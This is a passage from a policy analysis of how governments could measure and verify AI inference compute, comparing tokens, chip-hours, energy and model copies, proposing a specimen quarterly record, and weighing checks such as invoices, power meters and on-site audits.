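The length of the input matters more. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that an eight-chip server running the open model Mixtral 8x22B reached about 21,400 tokens a second with inputs of 500 tokens and about 2,200 with inputs of 20,000, with answers of 2,000 tokens in both cases. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that if all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips in use at the end of 2025 ran one large open model, they could write 20 billion tokens a second with inputs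 of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000.

Better software can also change the number of chip-hours within weeks. AMD's engineers made DeepSeek V4 run more than 100 times as fast on the company's chips within 26 days of the model's release, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance*. This is an extreme case because performance was very poor at first. Still, a fall in chip-hours may mean only that an operator has improved its code.

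Counting operations lets an official add inference to training compute or compare it with a cluster's capacity. But customers do not pay by the operation. An operator would usually calculate the figure from the number of tokens it processes and the design of its model, and the result depends on what the operator includes.

Calculating a model's arithmetic from finished tokens would leave out discarded work. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses together. The main model does arithmetic on wrong guesses that never reach the user, yet Epoch AI estimates that the method raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

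A model that performs more operations can be cheaper to run. Some models store a compressed version of the text they have processed. By Epoch AI's estimate, this roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed for attention for each token the model writes. It also greatly reduces the amount of data that chips must fetch, and fetching data is usually what slows them down. An operator that adopted this method would report more operations for the same answers but might need fewer chips.

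### Tokens

AI companies already count tokens, because they charge for them. Ansari examined six ways of monitoring inference, using May 2026 documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services.

| What the provider monitors | Commercial use in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Input and output tokens for each request | All four |
| Cached tokens and reasoning tokens | All four |
| Customer's identity, with traceable requests | All four, in varying depth |
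| Region that handles the request | Partial |
| Parts of the model that a request activates | Not offered |
| Energy used by a request | Not offered |

The activation records could help distinguish coding from other work, and operators' systems generate them internally. Energy per request is missing even though data centers have power meters and chips report their own power draw. Ansari attributes this to providers' product decisions. He rates energy monitoring as speculative, the lowest of four levels of readiness.

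The ratings cover whether a commercial feature exists, not whether it would be reliable if the provider wanted to misreport. They also cover only what providers offer to customers, and a company could meter every paying customer this way while keeping much looser records of its own researchers' use.

Coverage beyond the four is less even. *Workerville* (2026), a study of the safety of AI agents, ran six models from American and Chinese developers and could not report cached tokens because the providers did not consistently disclose them.

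Token totals can mislead in several ways, and caching is probably the worst for agents. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a run of 153 requests in which the total for each request included the whole conversation so far, up to 164,000 tokens. With caching, the model typically had to process only about 2,900 new tokens per request. An energy estimate based on these totals would have been about seventeen times too high.

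No fixed correction would account for input tokens read from the cache, because their share of the total varies widely. In *h1* (2026), a study of automated theorem proving, that share ranged from 55 to 97 percent, depending on the model, the problems and the surrounding software. The same input total could therefore require sixteen times as much new processing in one case as in another.

Hidden reasoning adds to the output. On the same tests, the six models in the Workerville study each generated between 4.9 and 13.9 million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model with its reasoning mode switched on, generated the most, and the next highest total was 8.6 million.

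Models also divide text differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which takes between four and nine tokens. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and found that the highest count for the same ordinary English text was only 1.22 times the lowest. The spread was no larger for programming languages, but it was more than fivefold for Tamil and Khmer. A country's token total could therefore fall sharply if its users changed models.

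Companies and governments do not always specify which tokens they are counting. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the energy and economics of AI, notes that some totals cover only output, while others cover everything a model processes. Google recently reported 1.2 billion tokens a second, which Epoch AI thinks very likely includes input. If inputs were eight times as long as outputs, only about 130 million tokens a second would be output.

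Aun and colleagues note that China's National Data Administration reported more than 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, so a national total is already possible. If the invented model processed all of those tokens, it would perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations a day, while a model a tenth of its size would perform a tenth as many.

### Requests, energy and copies

Requests are the easiest unit to understand. Providers log them and limit how many a customer can send, and Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025 at 2.6 billion messages a day. The count gives some idea of how widely people use a system, but it is a poor guide to the amount of inference, because one message may call for a single word and another for hours of work by an agent. Dividing tokens by requests gives an average, which can hide a few enormous requests.

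Data centers already meter their energy, but the totals, like those in the reports that governments collect, are hard to assign to particular models and uses. Google is the only leading developer that publishes energy per prompt, according to the emissions framework, and it gives a median of 0.24 watt-hours for text prompts in its Gemini apps. Customers cannot use this figure to calculate their own consumption because it covers all such prompts together. Outside estimates have been poor, with one putting a medium-length Gemini prompt at 1.6 to 2.2 watt-hours, well above Google's median.

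When better data is unavailable, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes 0.32 watt-hours per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 per 1,000 output tokens for the largest cloud companies. Applying these factors to all the tokens in the code-review example gives 34 megawatt-hours a day. Counting cached tokens as zero, which slightly understates their energy use, gives 5 megawatt-hours. The framework recommends treating cached input separately where providers disclose it. But even perfectly measured energy use could fall while the amount of work grew, because chips and models become more efficient.

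The number of copies comes closest to what officials want to know about AI labor. Operators could measure it, since the software that runs a model tracks the requests in progress. *Who Pays for the KV Cache?* (2026), a study of how to divide the cost of shared AI servers among customers, collected readings from such software twice a second on a rented H100.

It is hard to decide what to count. If each code review also includes 20 seconds of waiting for tests, about 690 reviews are open at any moment, but only 460 copies are writing. Any count also depends on the speed assumed for each copy. *Counting AGIs*, for example, quotes an estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten words a second each.

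Converting copies into an equivalent number of human workers is harder still. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 could generate about 19 trillion tokens a day. Eight hours of human thought is equivalent to about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5 would equal 80 million workers. But on software tasks with known human completion times, GPT-5 needed far more tokens per eight hours of human work, which gave an estimate of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

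A precise token count would narrow that range only somewhat. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the number of tokens per unit of useful work a poorly measured variable. That number also varies by task and changes with each new model.

### Recording chip-hours and tokens together

Aun and colleagues prove that when customers share chips, no meter can assign each request a number with all three of these properties: the numbers add up, they do not depend on other customers' traffic, and their total exactly matches the hardware used. This result is a mathematical reason for keeping more than one kind of record.

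The proof uses batching, in which users share each fetch of the model's parameters but not the fetches of their own stored text. Suppose the invented model's parameters fill 200 gigabytes and each user's text fills 2. Serving 50 users together means fetching 300 gigabytes for 50 tokens, or 6 gigabytes per token. Serving them one after another means fetching 202 gigabytes per token, about 34 times as much. A meter that ignores other traffic must give the same total in both cases, so it cannot match the amount the hardware fetches in both.

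Aun and colleagues propose solving this with two meters. One counts each customer's tokens, and the other records how many requests the chips were handling together. They tested this in a simulation based on measurements from three chips. When customers paid a flat price per token, the most overcharged customer paid 7.36 times as much per unit of chip time as the most undercharged. Adjusting for the model reduced the ratio to 2.39, and also accounting for how many requests shared the chips reduced it to 1.06. The study concerns fair billing, but an official trying to infer hardware use from tokens would face the same problem.

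Chip-hours and tokens are a simpler pair, and utilization can be estimated from the two together but not from either alone. DeepSeek published figures for one day in which its servers provided about 43,500 chip-hours. They received 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion came from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek's models use about 37 billion parameters per token, so processing the new input and generating the output took roughly 3.2 × 10²² operations, or 10 percent of what the chips could do at 8 bits. Each answer appeared at 20 to 22 tokens a second, so the models were writing about 93,000 answers at any moment.

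Reporting both chip-hours and tokens also allows a consistency check. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives DeepSeek's speeds per chip as 4,026 new input tokens or 1,850 output tokens a second. At those speeds, the day's tokens would need about 43,600 chip-hours, almost exactly the reported number. Both sets of figures come from DeepSeek, so the agreement does not confirm them. But if an operator reported the same chip-hours and half the tokens, an official would have reason to ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

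An unusual number of tokens per chip-hour would be weak evidence of concealment, because longer inputs, faster service or new software can change the number by a factor of ten or more. The comparison would be most useful for one operator and one model over time, with cached input, new input and output recorded separately. Where several models share the same chips, someone would also have to decide how to divide the hours among them.

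Companies would have commercial reasons to object. The emissions framework lists hardware utilization and the number of tokens a model serves among the data that providers may want to protect. A competitor that knew both totals for a model could calculate the chip time used per token and, with the public price, estimate the profit margin. DeepSeek voluntarily disclosed its figures and an estimated daily cost of $87,072 at rental prices. A company preparing to raise money or negotiate with a chip supplier might be less willing to do so.

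The two totals would also not distinguish the million attempts at one mathematics problem from a million short answers. A provider could also count the customers or projects that used more than a certain number of tokens in a day. It would then have to decide which requests belonged to the same effort, which might require looking at what its customers were asking.

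## Deciding who reports, what counts as inference and what the record contains

Different companies often hold the records of how many chip-hours a model used and how many tokens it generated. Suppose a hospital pays an AI developer for a model that summarizes patients' notes. The developer runs the model on chips it rents from a cloud provider, which leases them from the firm that owns them. Each of the four has only a partial record of the work.

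| | Knows from its own records | Usually has to ask someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Number, type and location of chips, and who leases them | Hours in use and the nature of the work |
| Cloud provider | Customer, chips rented, hours, power draw, network traffic | Model, tokens, purpose |
| Model developer | Model, tokens, paying account, its own staff's jobs | Use of its model on other companies' systems |
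| Business using the model | Purpose and its own users | Chips, hours and sometimes tokens |

The hospital knows best what the summaries are for, but it would be a poor source of quantities. Vendors of AI products sold by the seat report messages or seats but not tokens, so *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026), a method for companies that estimate emissions from the AI they buy, needs a separate procedure for those products. There are also too many businesses using AI for each to file a detailed quarterly report. There are few large chip owners, but an owner that leases out a whole building may know little more than the tenant's name. That leaves the cloud provider and the developer as the serious candidates for reporting.

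### The case for cloud providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the United States require cloud companies to identify their largest AI customers, much as banks must identify theirs. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate a customer's total operations without looking at its code or data. Customers who want thousands of chips also tend to negotiate a contract first, which gives the provider advance notice. Egan and Heim would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold, and the provider would cut off any customer who reached it without completing the identity check.

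The proposal covers training and excludes inference, mentioning oversight of inference only as a possible later tool. But the argument from billing also applies to inference, since an hour of inference appears on the same bill as an hour of training.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) includes inference. It proposes several roles for cloud providers. Record-keeping is among the easiest, because providers already collect most of the data for their own purposes and could hold the details until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them.

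Some data are easier for a customer to falsify than others. According to Heim and colleagues, customers can hardly falsify the type of chip they rent or the hours they use it. They could disguise their power use and network traffic, but probably only by running their work less efficiently. Some providers also measure how busy each chip is, but providers do not normally see the customer's code, data or model settings. A cloud provider can therefore report a reliable total of chip-hours, but not which model was used or the number of tokens.

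A cloud provider might be able to guess what a customer's workload is for. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the outside. They cite software that used measurements of the machines to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. However, the researchers who tested it had mostly run the workloads themselves, and an error rate of 5 percent may be too high when a mistake could lead to a report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues also suggest asking customers to declare what they are running. Those declarations seem the better starting point for a regular record, with the measurements as a check.

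The main objection to this arrangement is privacy. Ansari notes that monitoring inference is more intrusive than monitoring training, because individual requests directly concern the people who send them. A cloud company that read the hospital's requests to classify them would learn about patients. Egan, Heim and their co-authors reply that a provider can add up hours without opening a customer's files. Heim and colleagues add that only a few companies have very large workloads, and that European data-protection law mainly protects individuals.

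The reply is convincing for chip-hours and for tokens, which developers already count for billing. It is weaker for purpose and type of customer. If an intelligence agency were the only government customer at a site, reporting the site's total government use would reveal how much the agency used. A reporting rule can avoid this by merging small groups of customers. Heim and colleagues also warn that some measurements taken inside the machines could expose details of customers' data, which is a reason to leave those measurements out of a routine record.

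The case for having cloud providers report also depends on their independence from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a separate company has a record of the chip hours they use. Google runs its models on its own chips, so it would be keeping records on itself. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of covering such in-house computing. Heim and colleagues would include it and recommend extra outside scrutiny, because a company that both owns the chips and develops the models has a strong incentive to misreport. Close financial partnerships between cloud providers and developers create a milder form of the same problem.

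Requiring companies to keep records may also achieve little without penalties. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely failed to file the reports required by the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, when regulators weren't enforcing the law. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### Making the company that runs the model responsible

A government could divide the reporting duty between the cloud provider and its customer, since the provider has reliable data only on total chip-hours and the customer has the rest. The company that decides which jobs a group of chips runs would file the full record, and the cloud provider would file only the total chip-hours under each large contract.

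The company that runs a model would file the record, even if another company developed the model or owns the chips. OpenAI would file if it served its own model on rented chips, and Microsoft would file if it served the same model to its own customers. A retailer would file if it downloaded an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can obtain, and ran it on rented chips. Ansari similarly separates the developer, the deploying company and the user when he analyzes who might evade oversight, because these are often three different parties at the inference stage.

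Under this arrangement, a developer would not have to report all the inference done with its model, so an official who wanted that total would have to add up the entries for the model in several companies' records. The alternative is to have developers collect figures from everyone who runs their models, which is feasible under a license but not for a model that strangers have downloaded.

### Token generation inside training

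Whoever files the record has to sort its chip-hours into categories. The hardest jobs to classify are those in which a model generates text during development. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating these attempts, known as rollouts, involves the same computation as answering a user. Developers also use models to write synthetic training data and test their safety by having them answer large sets of questions.

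Rollouts can take up most of the time in reinforcement learning. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which they took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and, for long outputs, more than 90 percent of the time in each training step. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports a mean of 64 percent, with a range of 58 to 71 percent, over the first 20 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model.

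The effect on a whole project can be large. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two small models for Cantonese, reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours and all other training took 327. In the main stage of reinforcement learning, generating text took 81 percent of the time for one model and 87 percent for the other. Generating text therefore took roughly 70 percent of all training chip-hours. The project built on existing models, so this total excludes their original pre-training. The share could be much lower for a leading developer that does its own pre-training.

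The Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024 would have left some of these cases unclear. The Federal Register text defines training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power" and gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. A rollout is part of such a process, so it probably counts, but a company could argue that rollouts come before the learning, since the model learns only when its parameters change. Synthetic data is harder to classify, because the model that generates it does not learn from it, and the model that will learn from it may not exist yet. A safety test changes no parameters, so it does not fit the definition of training, but it does not serve a customer either.

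Europe's definition of training is broader and includes synthetic data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to changes in a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. This suits a threshold meant to estimate a model's capabilities, but it is awkward to apply in a quarterly record, because a developer may discard much of the synthetic text and may not know for months which model will be trained on the rest.

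A simpler approach is to classify each chip-hour once, by the purpose of the job at the time. Rollouts and synthetic data would count as training, and safety tests of unreleased models would count as experiments. Requests from the company's staff, or from AI agents working for them, would count as internal inference. If an agent designs and starts an experiment, the chip-hours used to run the agent would count as internal inference, and those used by the experiment itself would count as experiments. *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* provides a precedent for keeping development separate, since it puts all model development, including the final training runs, on a different line from the service that a customer buys.

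Classifying by purpose fails when a model learns from real work. Suppose a developer has a model fix bugs in the company's own software and then trains it on the results. The same chip-hours produce both useful work and training data. If officials scrutinize internal inference more than training, the developer has a reason to report all of those hours as training. The record should therefore have a separate line, under training, for hours spent generating tokens, so that an official could calculate the inference share with or without those hours.

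The size of this line depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip-hours. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. If a model trains on everything it generates, generation accounts for about a quarter of the operations but can take 60 percent or more of the chip-hours, because chips usually run at low utilization when generating tokens.

Some of a training job's time is spent waiting. In one step described in *EfficientRollout*, the model finished 99 percent of its attempts within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. Counting the whole period as training makes sense because the job still held the chips while it waited.

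### Which accounting principles carry over

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for counting the money and computation that go into developing a model. They want to stop companies from leaving out spending or computation to stay under legal thresholds. Their definition of development includes data curation, training and testing but excludes "operations", which presumably means running the finished model.

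Three of the principles work for inference with little change. Companies may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical, they must file itemized reports that justify their estimates and exemptions, and regulators should update the standards regularly. For example, a company that runs two models on the same server could estimate how many hours each one used and explain its method. Frequent updates are riskier for a record than for a threshold, because a new definition can change the reported figures in a way that looks like a change in use. An agency could have companies report one quarter under both the old and the new definitions.

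The principle of counting everything a project uses is too broad for a quarterly inference record. Casper and colleagues criticize DeepSeek for reporting a cost of less than $6 million for its V3 model, because the figure left out another model that V3 had learned from. Including that model makes sense for finding out what it took to build V3. But a quarterly record is meant to show what the chips did in those three months, and adding another model's training from an earlier quarter would count the same hours twice. Casper and colleagues also want developers to count the computation behind outside models they pay to use, but in an inference record, the company that runs those models has already reported it.

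Part of that principle carries over. Casper and colleagues want developers to count abandoned versions of a model as well as the one they release. The Cantonese project's reinforcement learning took 2,472 chip-hours including failed attempts, about 46% more than the 1,697 for the successful runs. A record based on chip-hours would include the failures automatically.

The exemption for open resources does not carry over to inference. Casper and colleagues would let a developer leave out the computation used to create a model it has downloaded for free, because the figure is often impossible to find and everyone already has access to the model. Neither reason applies to running the model. The company that runs it knows how many computing hours it used, and an open-weight model needs as many chips as a closed model of the same design.

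They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that companies do not cut back on safety to stay under a threshold. But leaving safety work out of a quarterly record would create an unexplained gap between the hours reported and the hours available, and would hide how much work AI copies do monitoring other AI systems, which officials may want to know. A separate line for safety work would be better. If a government used the total to set a fee or a limit, however, the reason for an exemption would apply again.

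The remaining principle, separate thresholds for cost and computation, is less useful for inference. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can trade one for the other in training, for instance by paying people to write data instead of having a model generate it. A company that runs a model is less able to do this because much of its spending is on chip time.

### Thresholds, deadlines and confidentiality

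A reporting threshold for inference should apply to the total number of chips a company uses, owned or rented, because a company can spread inference over many small sites. One thousand chips running through a 90-day quarter provide 2.16 million chip-hours. At the daily rate given earlier, DeepSeek's service would have used about 3.9 million chip-hours in a quarter, which is above a threshold equivalent to 1,000 chips but below one equivalent to 10,000. The rule would also have to convert hours on different chips into hours on a standard chip.

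Egan and Heim expect a training threshold to separate companies cleanly, because most will use either far less compute than the threshold or far more. An inference threshold probably won't separate them as cleanly, because the number of users can change gradually. A company near an inference threshold might appear in the record one quarter and disappear the next. An inference rule could make the series easier to follow by requiring the full record for another seven quarters, a period for which the 2024 proposal required only short statements.

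Quarterly reports are frequent enough to show trends, but a quarterly total can hide a short surge. A company that reports 21.6 million chip-hours of internal inference may have used 10,000 chips all quarter, or 100,000 chips for nine days. Reporting the highest daily figure in each category as well would distinguish the two cases without requiring daily reports.

Companies would need to add up the totals as they go. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers some customers an option under which it keeps none. Many records of individual requests would therefore be gone by the end of a quarter. A running total would let companies report their usage without keeping users' text for longer.

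The Defense Production Act keeps companies' answers confidential unless the president determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. This protection would make companies more willing to disclose figures that reveal their costs, but the public would learn nothing unless the agency published combined totals. Heim and colleagues favor aggregated and anonymous statistics, but these are hard to produce for a small industry. If only two companies accounted for most of a category, each could subtract its own figure from the published total and learn roughly what the other had reported. The agency might have to combine categories or delay publication.

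How hard the record is to prepare would depend mainly on how a company assigns its chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes sorting computation into categories as the main difficulty in such a measurement. A company could produce most of the record automatically if its software requires a label for each job before assigning chips, but it would have to estimate if its researchers share a pool of chips without labels. European Commission guidelines (2025) ask developers to report training computation to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. The same precision would be enough here.

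Open-weight models make the choice of threshold more important because their developers cannot see how much other people run them, and many of the companies running them are small. A cloud provider could report the combined hours of all customers below the threshold, with the purpose marked as unknown. This would show how much rented computing the detailed records leave out, but not how much of it was inference. Use of models on people's own computers would still go unreported. Ansari likewise treats local use as a limit on what oversight through commercial providers can cover.

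### A specimen quarterly record

A hypothetical developer controls 100,000 H100 chips. It owns 60,000 and rents 40,000 from a cloud provider to serve its customers. In a 90-day quarter, the chips provide 216 million chip-hours.

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 75.6 | 35% |
| *of which generating tokens* | *45.4* | *21%* |
| Experiments, including safety tests | 21.6 | 10% |
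| Serving customers | 54.0 | 25% |
| Internal inference | 21.6 | 10% |
| Idle | 43.2 | 20% |
| Total | 216.0 | 100% |

Inference, which includes both serving customers and internal inference, takes 75.6 million chip-hours. That is 35 percent of all chip-hours and 44 percent of those in use, so anyone who quotes a share has to say which total it refers to. A chip counts as idle when no job is assigned to it. A chip that has a model loaded and is waiting for requests counts as serving, because it is not available for other work.

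The record then describes the inference. The developer serves its own model (the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters) and a smaller open-weight model from another company.

| | Own model, for customers | Open-weight model, for customers | Own model, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours (millions) | 45 | 9 | 21.6 |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 20 billion | 100 billion |
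| New input tokens (trillions) | 162 | 162 | 86 |
| Cached input tokens (trillions) | 300 | 100 | 778 |
| Output tokens (trillions) | 40.5 | 40.5 | 17.3 |
| Location of chips | Virginia and Ireland | Ireland | Texas |
| Customer class, by chip-hours | 60% businesses, 30% consumers, 10% government | 100% businesses | Own staff: 70% coding, 30% research |
| Hosting contract | Rented, contract 17 | Rented, contract 17 | Owned chips |

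These figures use the processing speeds from the code-review example and assume that the smaller model runs five times as fast. The two models process the same number of new input tokens and generate the same number of output tokens for customers, but the larger one needs five times as many chip-hours, so the record includes both tokens and chip-hours.

The internal column shows how much inference the company runs for its own staff, which a report of capacity does not. A total of 17.3 trillion tokens in 90 days is about 2.2 million a second. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, an average of about 44,000 copies are writing for the company's staff at any moment. The record also gives the broad purpose of this work, although the company has to rely on its own labels to separate coding from research.

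The model field should give the model's version and its number of active parameters. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes all later development by the same provider. This definition suits safety duties that should follow a model through its updates, but it is too coarse for an inference record, because two versions of what is legally one model could need very different numbers of chips.

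Location should come from the list of chips, not from the region a customer selects. Ansari notes that the available data on regions show where a service accepts and routes a request, not where the chips that answered it are. Amazon's service, for example, can route requests across several regions.

### Two errors in adding up inference

The first error is to count token generation during training as inference. In the specimen, generation takes 60 percent of training time, or 45.4 million chip-hours. Adding these to the 75.6 million chip-hours of inference gives 121 million and raises the inference share from 35 to 56 percent. If the developer changed its definition between two quarters, an official would see reported inference grow by 60 percent even though the chips did the same work. If the developer added the hours to inference without removing them from training, the categories would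 sum to 261 million chip-hours, more than the chips could provide.

The other error is counting the same serving in two companies' reports. The developer serves its customers on the cloud provider's chips, and both companies could reasonably describe the 54 million chip-hours as theirs. An official who added the two reports would get 129.6 million chip-hours of inference, 71 percent too many. If the cloud provider leased its chips from another firm that also reported, the official would count the serving a third time.

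The hosting contract field prevents this. The developer and the cloud provider both give contract number 17, so the official can match their reports. The official then takes the hours of inference from the developer's report and uses the provider's figure only for comparison. The provider would report 86.4 million chip-hours for the 40,000 rented chips, and the developer would account for them as 54 million hours of serving and 32.4 million idle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar comparison of declared uses with total capacity.

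An official who made both errors would count 175 million chip-hours of inference, or 81 percent of the developer's chip capacity. The correct share is 35 percent.

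## Checking the reports

Matching contract numbers keeps an official from counting the same hours twice, but it relies on companies reporting their hours and tokens truthfully. A regulator could use several methods to test whether they do, but the ones hardest to cheat are also the most expensive. The readiness column below draws on Ansari's taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms, except in the first row, where the check requires only the record.

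| Check | What it can establish | What it assumes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing hours with tokens | The two figures fit together | A known speed for each model | Possible once companies file both |
| Invoices | Chips rented and for how long | A provider independent of its customer | Deployable |
| Electricity | Roughly how hard a site worked | Known power draw, no undeclared sites | Deployable for coarse checks |
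| On-site audit | Sampled entries match logs and machines | Complete logs and a complete list of sites | Deployable |
| Signed statements from chips | What software a chip loaded | Secure keys, participation by every chip | Commercial hardware exists, but not to a regulator's standard |
| Meters inside chips | Operations performed | Secure new hardware | Needs years of research and development |

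### Comparing chip-hours with tokens

The developer in the specimen record reported 54 million chip-hours of serving customers. If those chips had spent all their time writing the invented model's output at 500 tokens a second each, they would have produced

54 million × 3,600 × 500 ≈ 9.7 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 97 trillion. Suppose the developer reports only 60 trillion output tokens and gives no further detail. The missing 37 trillion correspond to 20.7 million chip-hours, or about 9,600 chips running all quarter. There are several innocent explanations.

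| Explanation | What would have to be true | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower throughput | Chips averaged 309 tokens a second | Requests handled together, speed promised to users, software changes |
| Spare capacity | Chips waited for requests 38% of the time | Hours with no request in progress |
| Longer new inputs | Chips also read about 149 trillion new input tokens | Count of new input tokens |
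| Longer stored text | Each conversation filled more memory, so batches shrank | Cached tokens, average length of text |

If none of these explains the gap, the developer has either left out tokens or reported other work as serving. If the chips had spent the missing hours on internal inference at the same speed, about 96,000 AI copies would have been writing for the developer around the clock, on top of the 44,000 it declared.

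The simple calculation can also raise a false alarm. The specimen shows 81 trillion output tokens for customers, 16 trillion fewer than the calculation predicts, though nothing in it is false. The difference arises because half of the serving time went to reading input and the smaller of the two models runs five times as fast. Using the separate figures removes the discrepancy. For the developer's own model, 40.5 trillion output tokens at 500 a second take 22.5 million chip-hours, and 162 trillion new input tokens at 2,000 a second take another 22.5 million, which adds up to the 45 million that the developer reported.

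The specimen balances exactly because its figures came from those speeds. A real regulator would need an independent source for the speeds, because using the developer's own estimates would make the check circular. An inspector could watch the developer run each model on one server with short, medium and long inputs, and repeat the test after major software changes. The regulator would still have to allow some margin. At 20 percent, up to 10.8 million of the 54 million serving hours could remain unexplained, which is half as many as the developer declared for internal inference.

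The check can also point to unreported chips. If the developer reported 150 trillion output tokens, its listed chips would have had to average 772 tokens a second each, well above the tested speed. The official would have reason to ask whether the company was using chips it had not listed. But a developer that controls both figures can make them agree, so the regulator needs information from outside the company.

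### Invoices

Cloud providers' bills are the easiest outside evidence to get. Ansari rates such records as currently deployable, since providers already keep them. Their main limitation is that one provider's records do not cover a customer's use of other providers or chips that the customer owns.

In the specimen, invoices would confirm the 86.4 million hours on the 40,000 rented chips, but not that the chips were serving for 54 million of those hours and idle for the rest, since a customer usually pays for reserved chips either way. The developer runs all of its internal inference on the 60,000 chips it owns, which generate no rental invoices.

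The developer's bills to its customers would help check the number of tokens it reports. If it charged $10 per million output tokens, 60 trillion tokens would bring in $600 million and 97 trillion would bring in $970 million. A developer that underreported its tokens would have to explain why its revenue was so high, and financial auditors already examine revenue. The check is less reliable for monthly subscriptions, because their price does not change with use.

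### Electricity

Power meters cover owned and rented chips alike. If an eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts when busy, as in the code-review example, and 3 when idle, 54 million chip-hours of serving and 32.4 million idle chip-hours on the rented chips would use about 80,000 megawatt-hours in the quarter, excluding cooling. The total would be 108,000 megawatt-hours, or 36 percent more, if the chips reported as idle had been working.

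A meter could detect that difference, but the reading would not be conclusive, because chips that wait on memory draw less power than chips doing arithmetic at full speed. If every server had worked all quarter at an average of 7.4 kilowatts, the total would also be about 80,000 megawatt-hours. The regulator would need power readings for each kind of work, preferably hourly, since a chip that alternates between working and idling has a different power profile from one that works steadily at lower power.

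A meter is even less useful for checking what kind of work the chips did, a weakness the data-center energy rules share. Ansari adds that no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power readings alone. Classification software that also uses network and chip readings does better, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who try to mislead it. The software also depends on training and inference continuing to look different. Serving a model to customers involves the same computation as serving it to the company's own engineers, so power readings could not distinguish the two.

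*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, suggests retrofitting data centers with power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and send signed readings. These devices would give a regulator more confidence in the measurements, but the brief acknowledges that they cannot verify anything that happens inside the computation.

### On-site audits

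An auditor can examine information that meters and invoices don't capture. The developer's scheduling software records which job each server was assigned to at each moment, and its serving software records which account sent each request. An auditor could pick servers and hours at random, compare their reported categories with these logs, and check that the machines in the building match the list of chips.

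An auditor can detect a large error with a fairly small sample. If the developer had put 10 percent of its serving hours in the wrong category, a random sample of 50 server-hours would have a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one misclassified hour. If only 1 percent were wrong, the chance would fall to about 40 percent, and the auditor would need to sample about 300 server-hours to raise it to 95 percent. This assumes that the auditor chooses the sample, recognizes a wrong entry and has genuine logs. The company would also have to keep its job logs until the audit.

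Audits matter most for internal inference, because it produces no sale and, on chips the company owns, no rental bill. An auditor can confirm from account records that a request came from an employee or from an AI agent working for the company. The auditor would have more trouble confirming whether the work was coding or research without reading some of the requests, which raises the privacy objection again. A regulator might therefore accept the company's labels for purpose and audit only the hours, tokens and accounts.

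No audit of declared sites can find chips that the company has not declared. A registry that tracks each chip from factory to disposal would help. Ansari rates both such a registry and software that checks a chip's location as near-term. To check the location, a trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic question and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. According to research he cites, setting up and running a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The network would show where a registered chip is but not what work it does.

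Ansari rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. He cites a four-level scale for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. A regulator could therefore begin ordinary audits now but should not expect them to withstand a determined effort to deceive.

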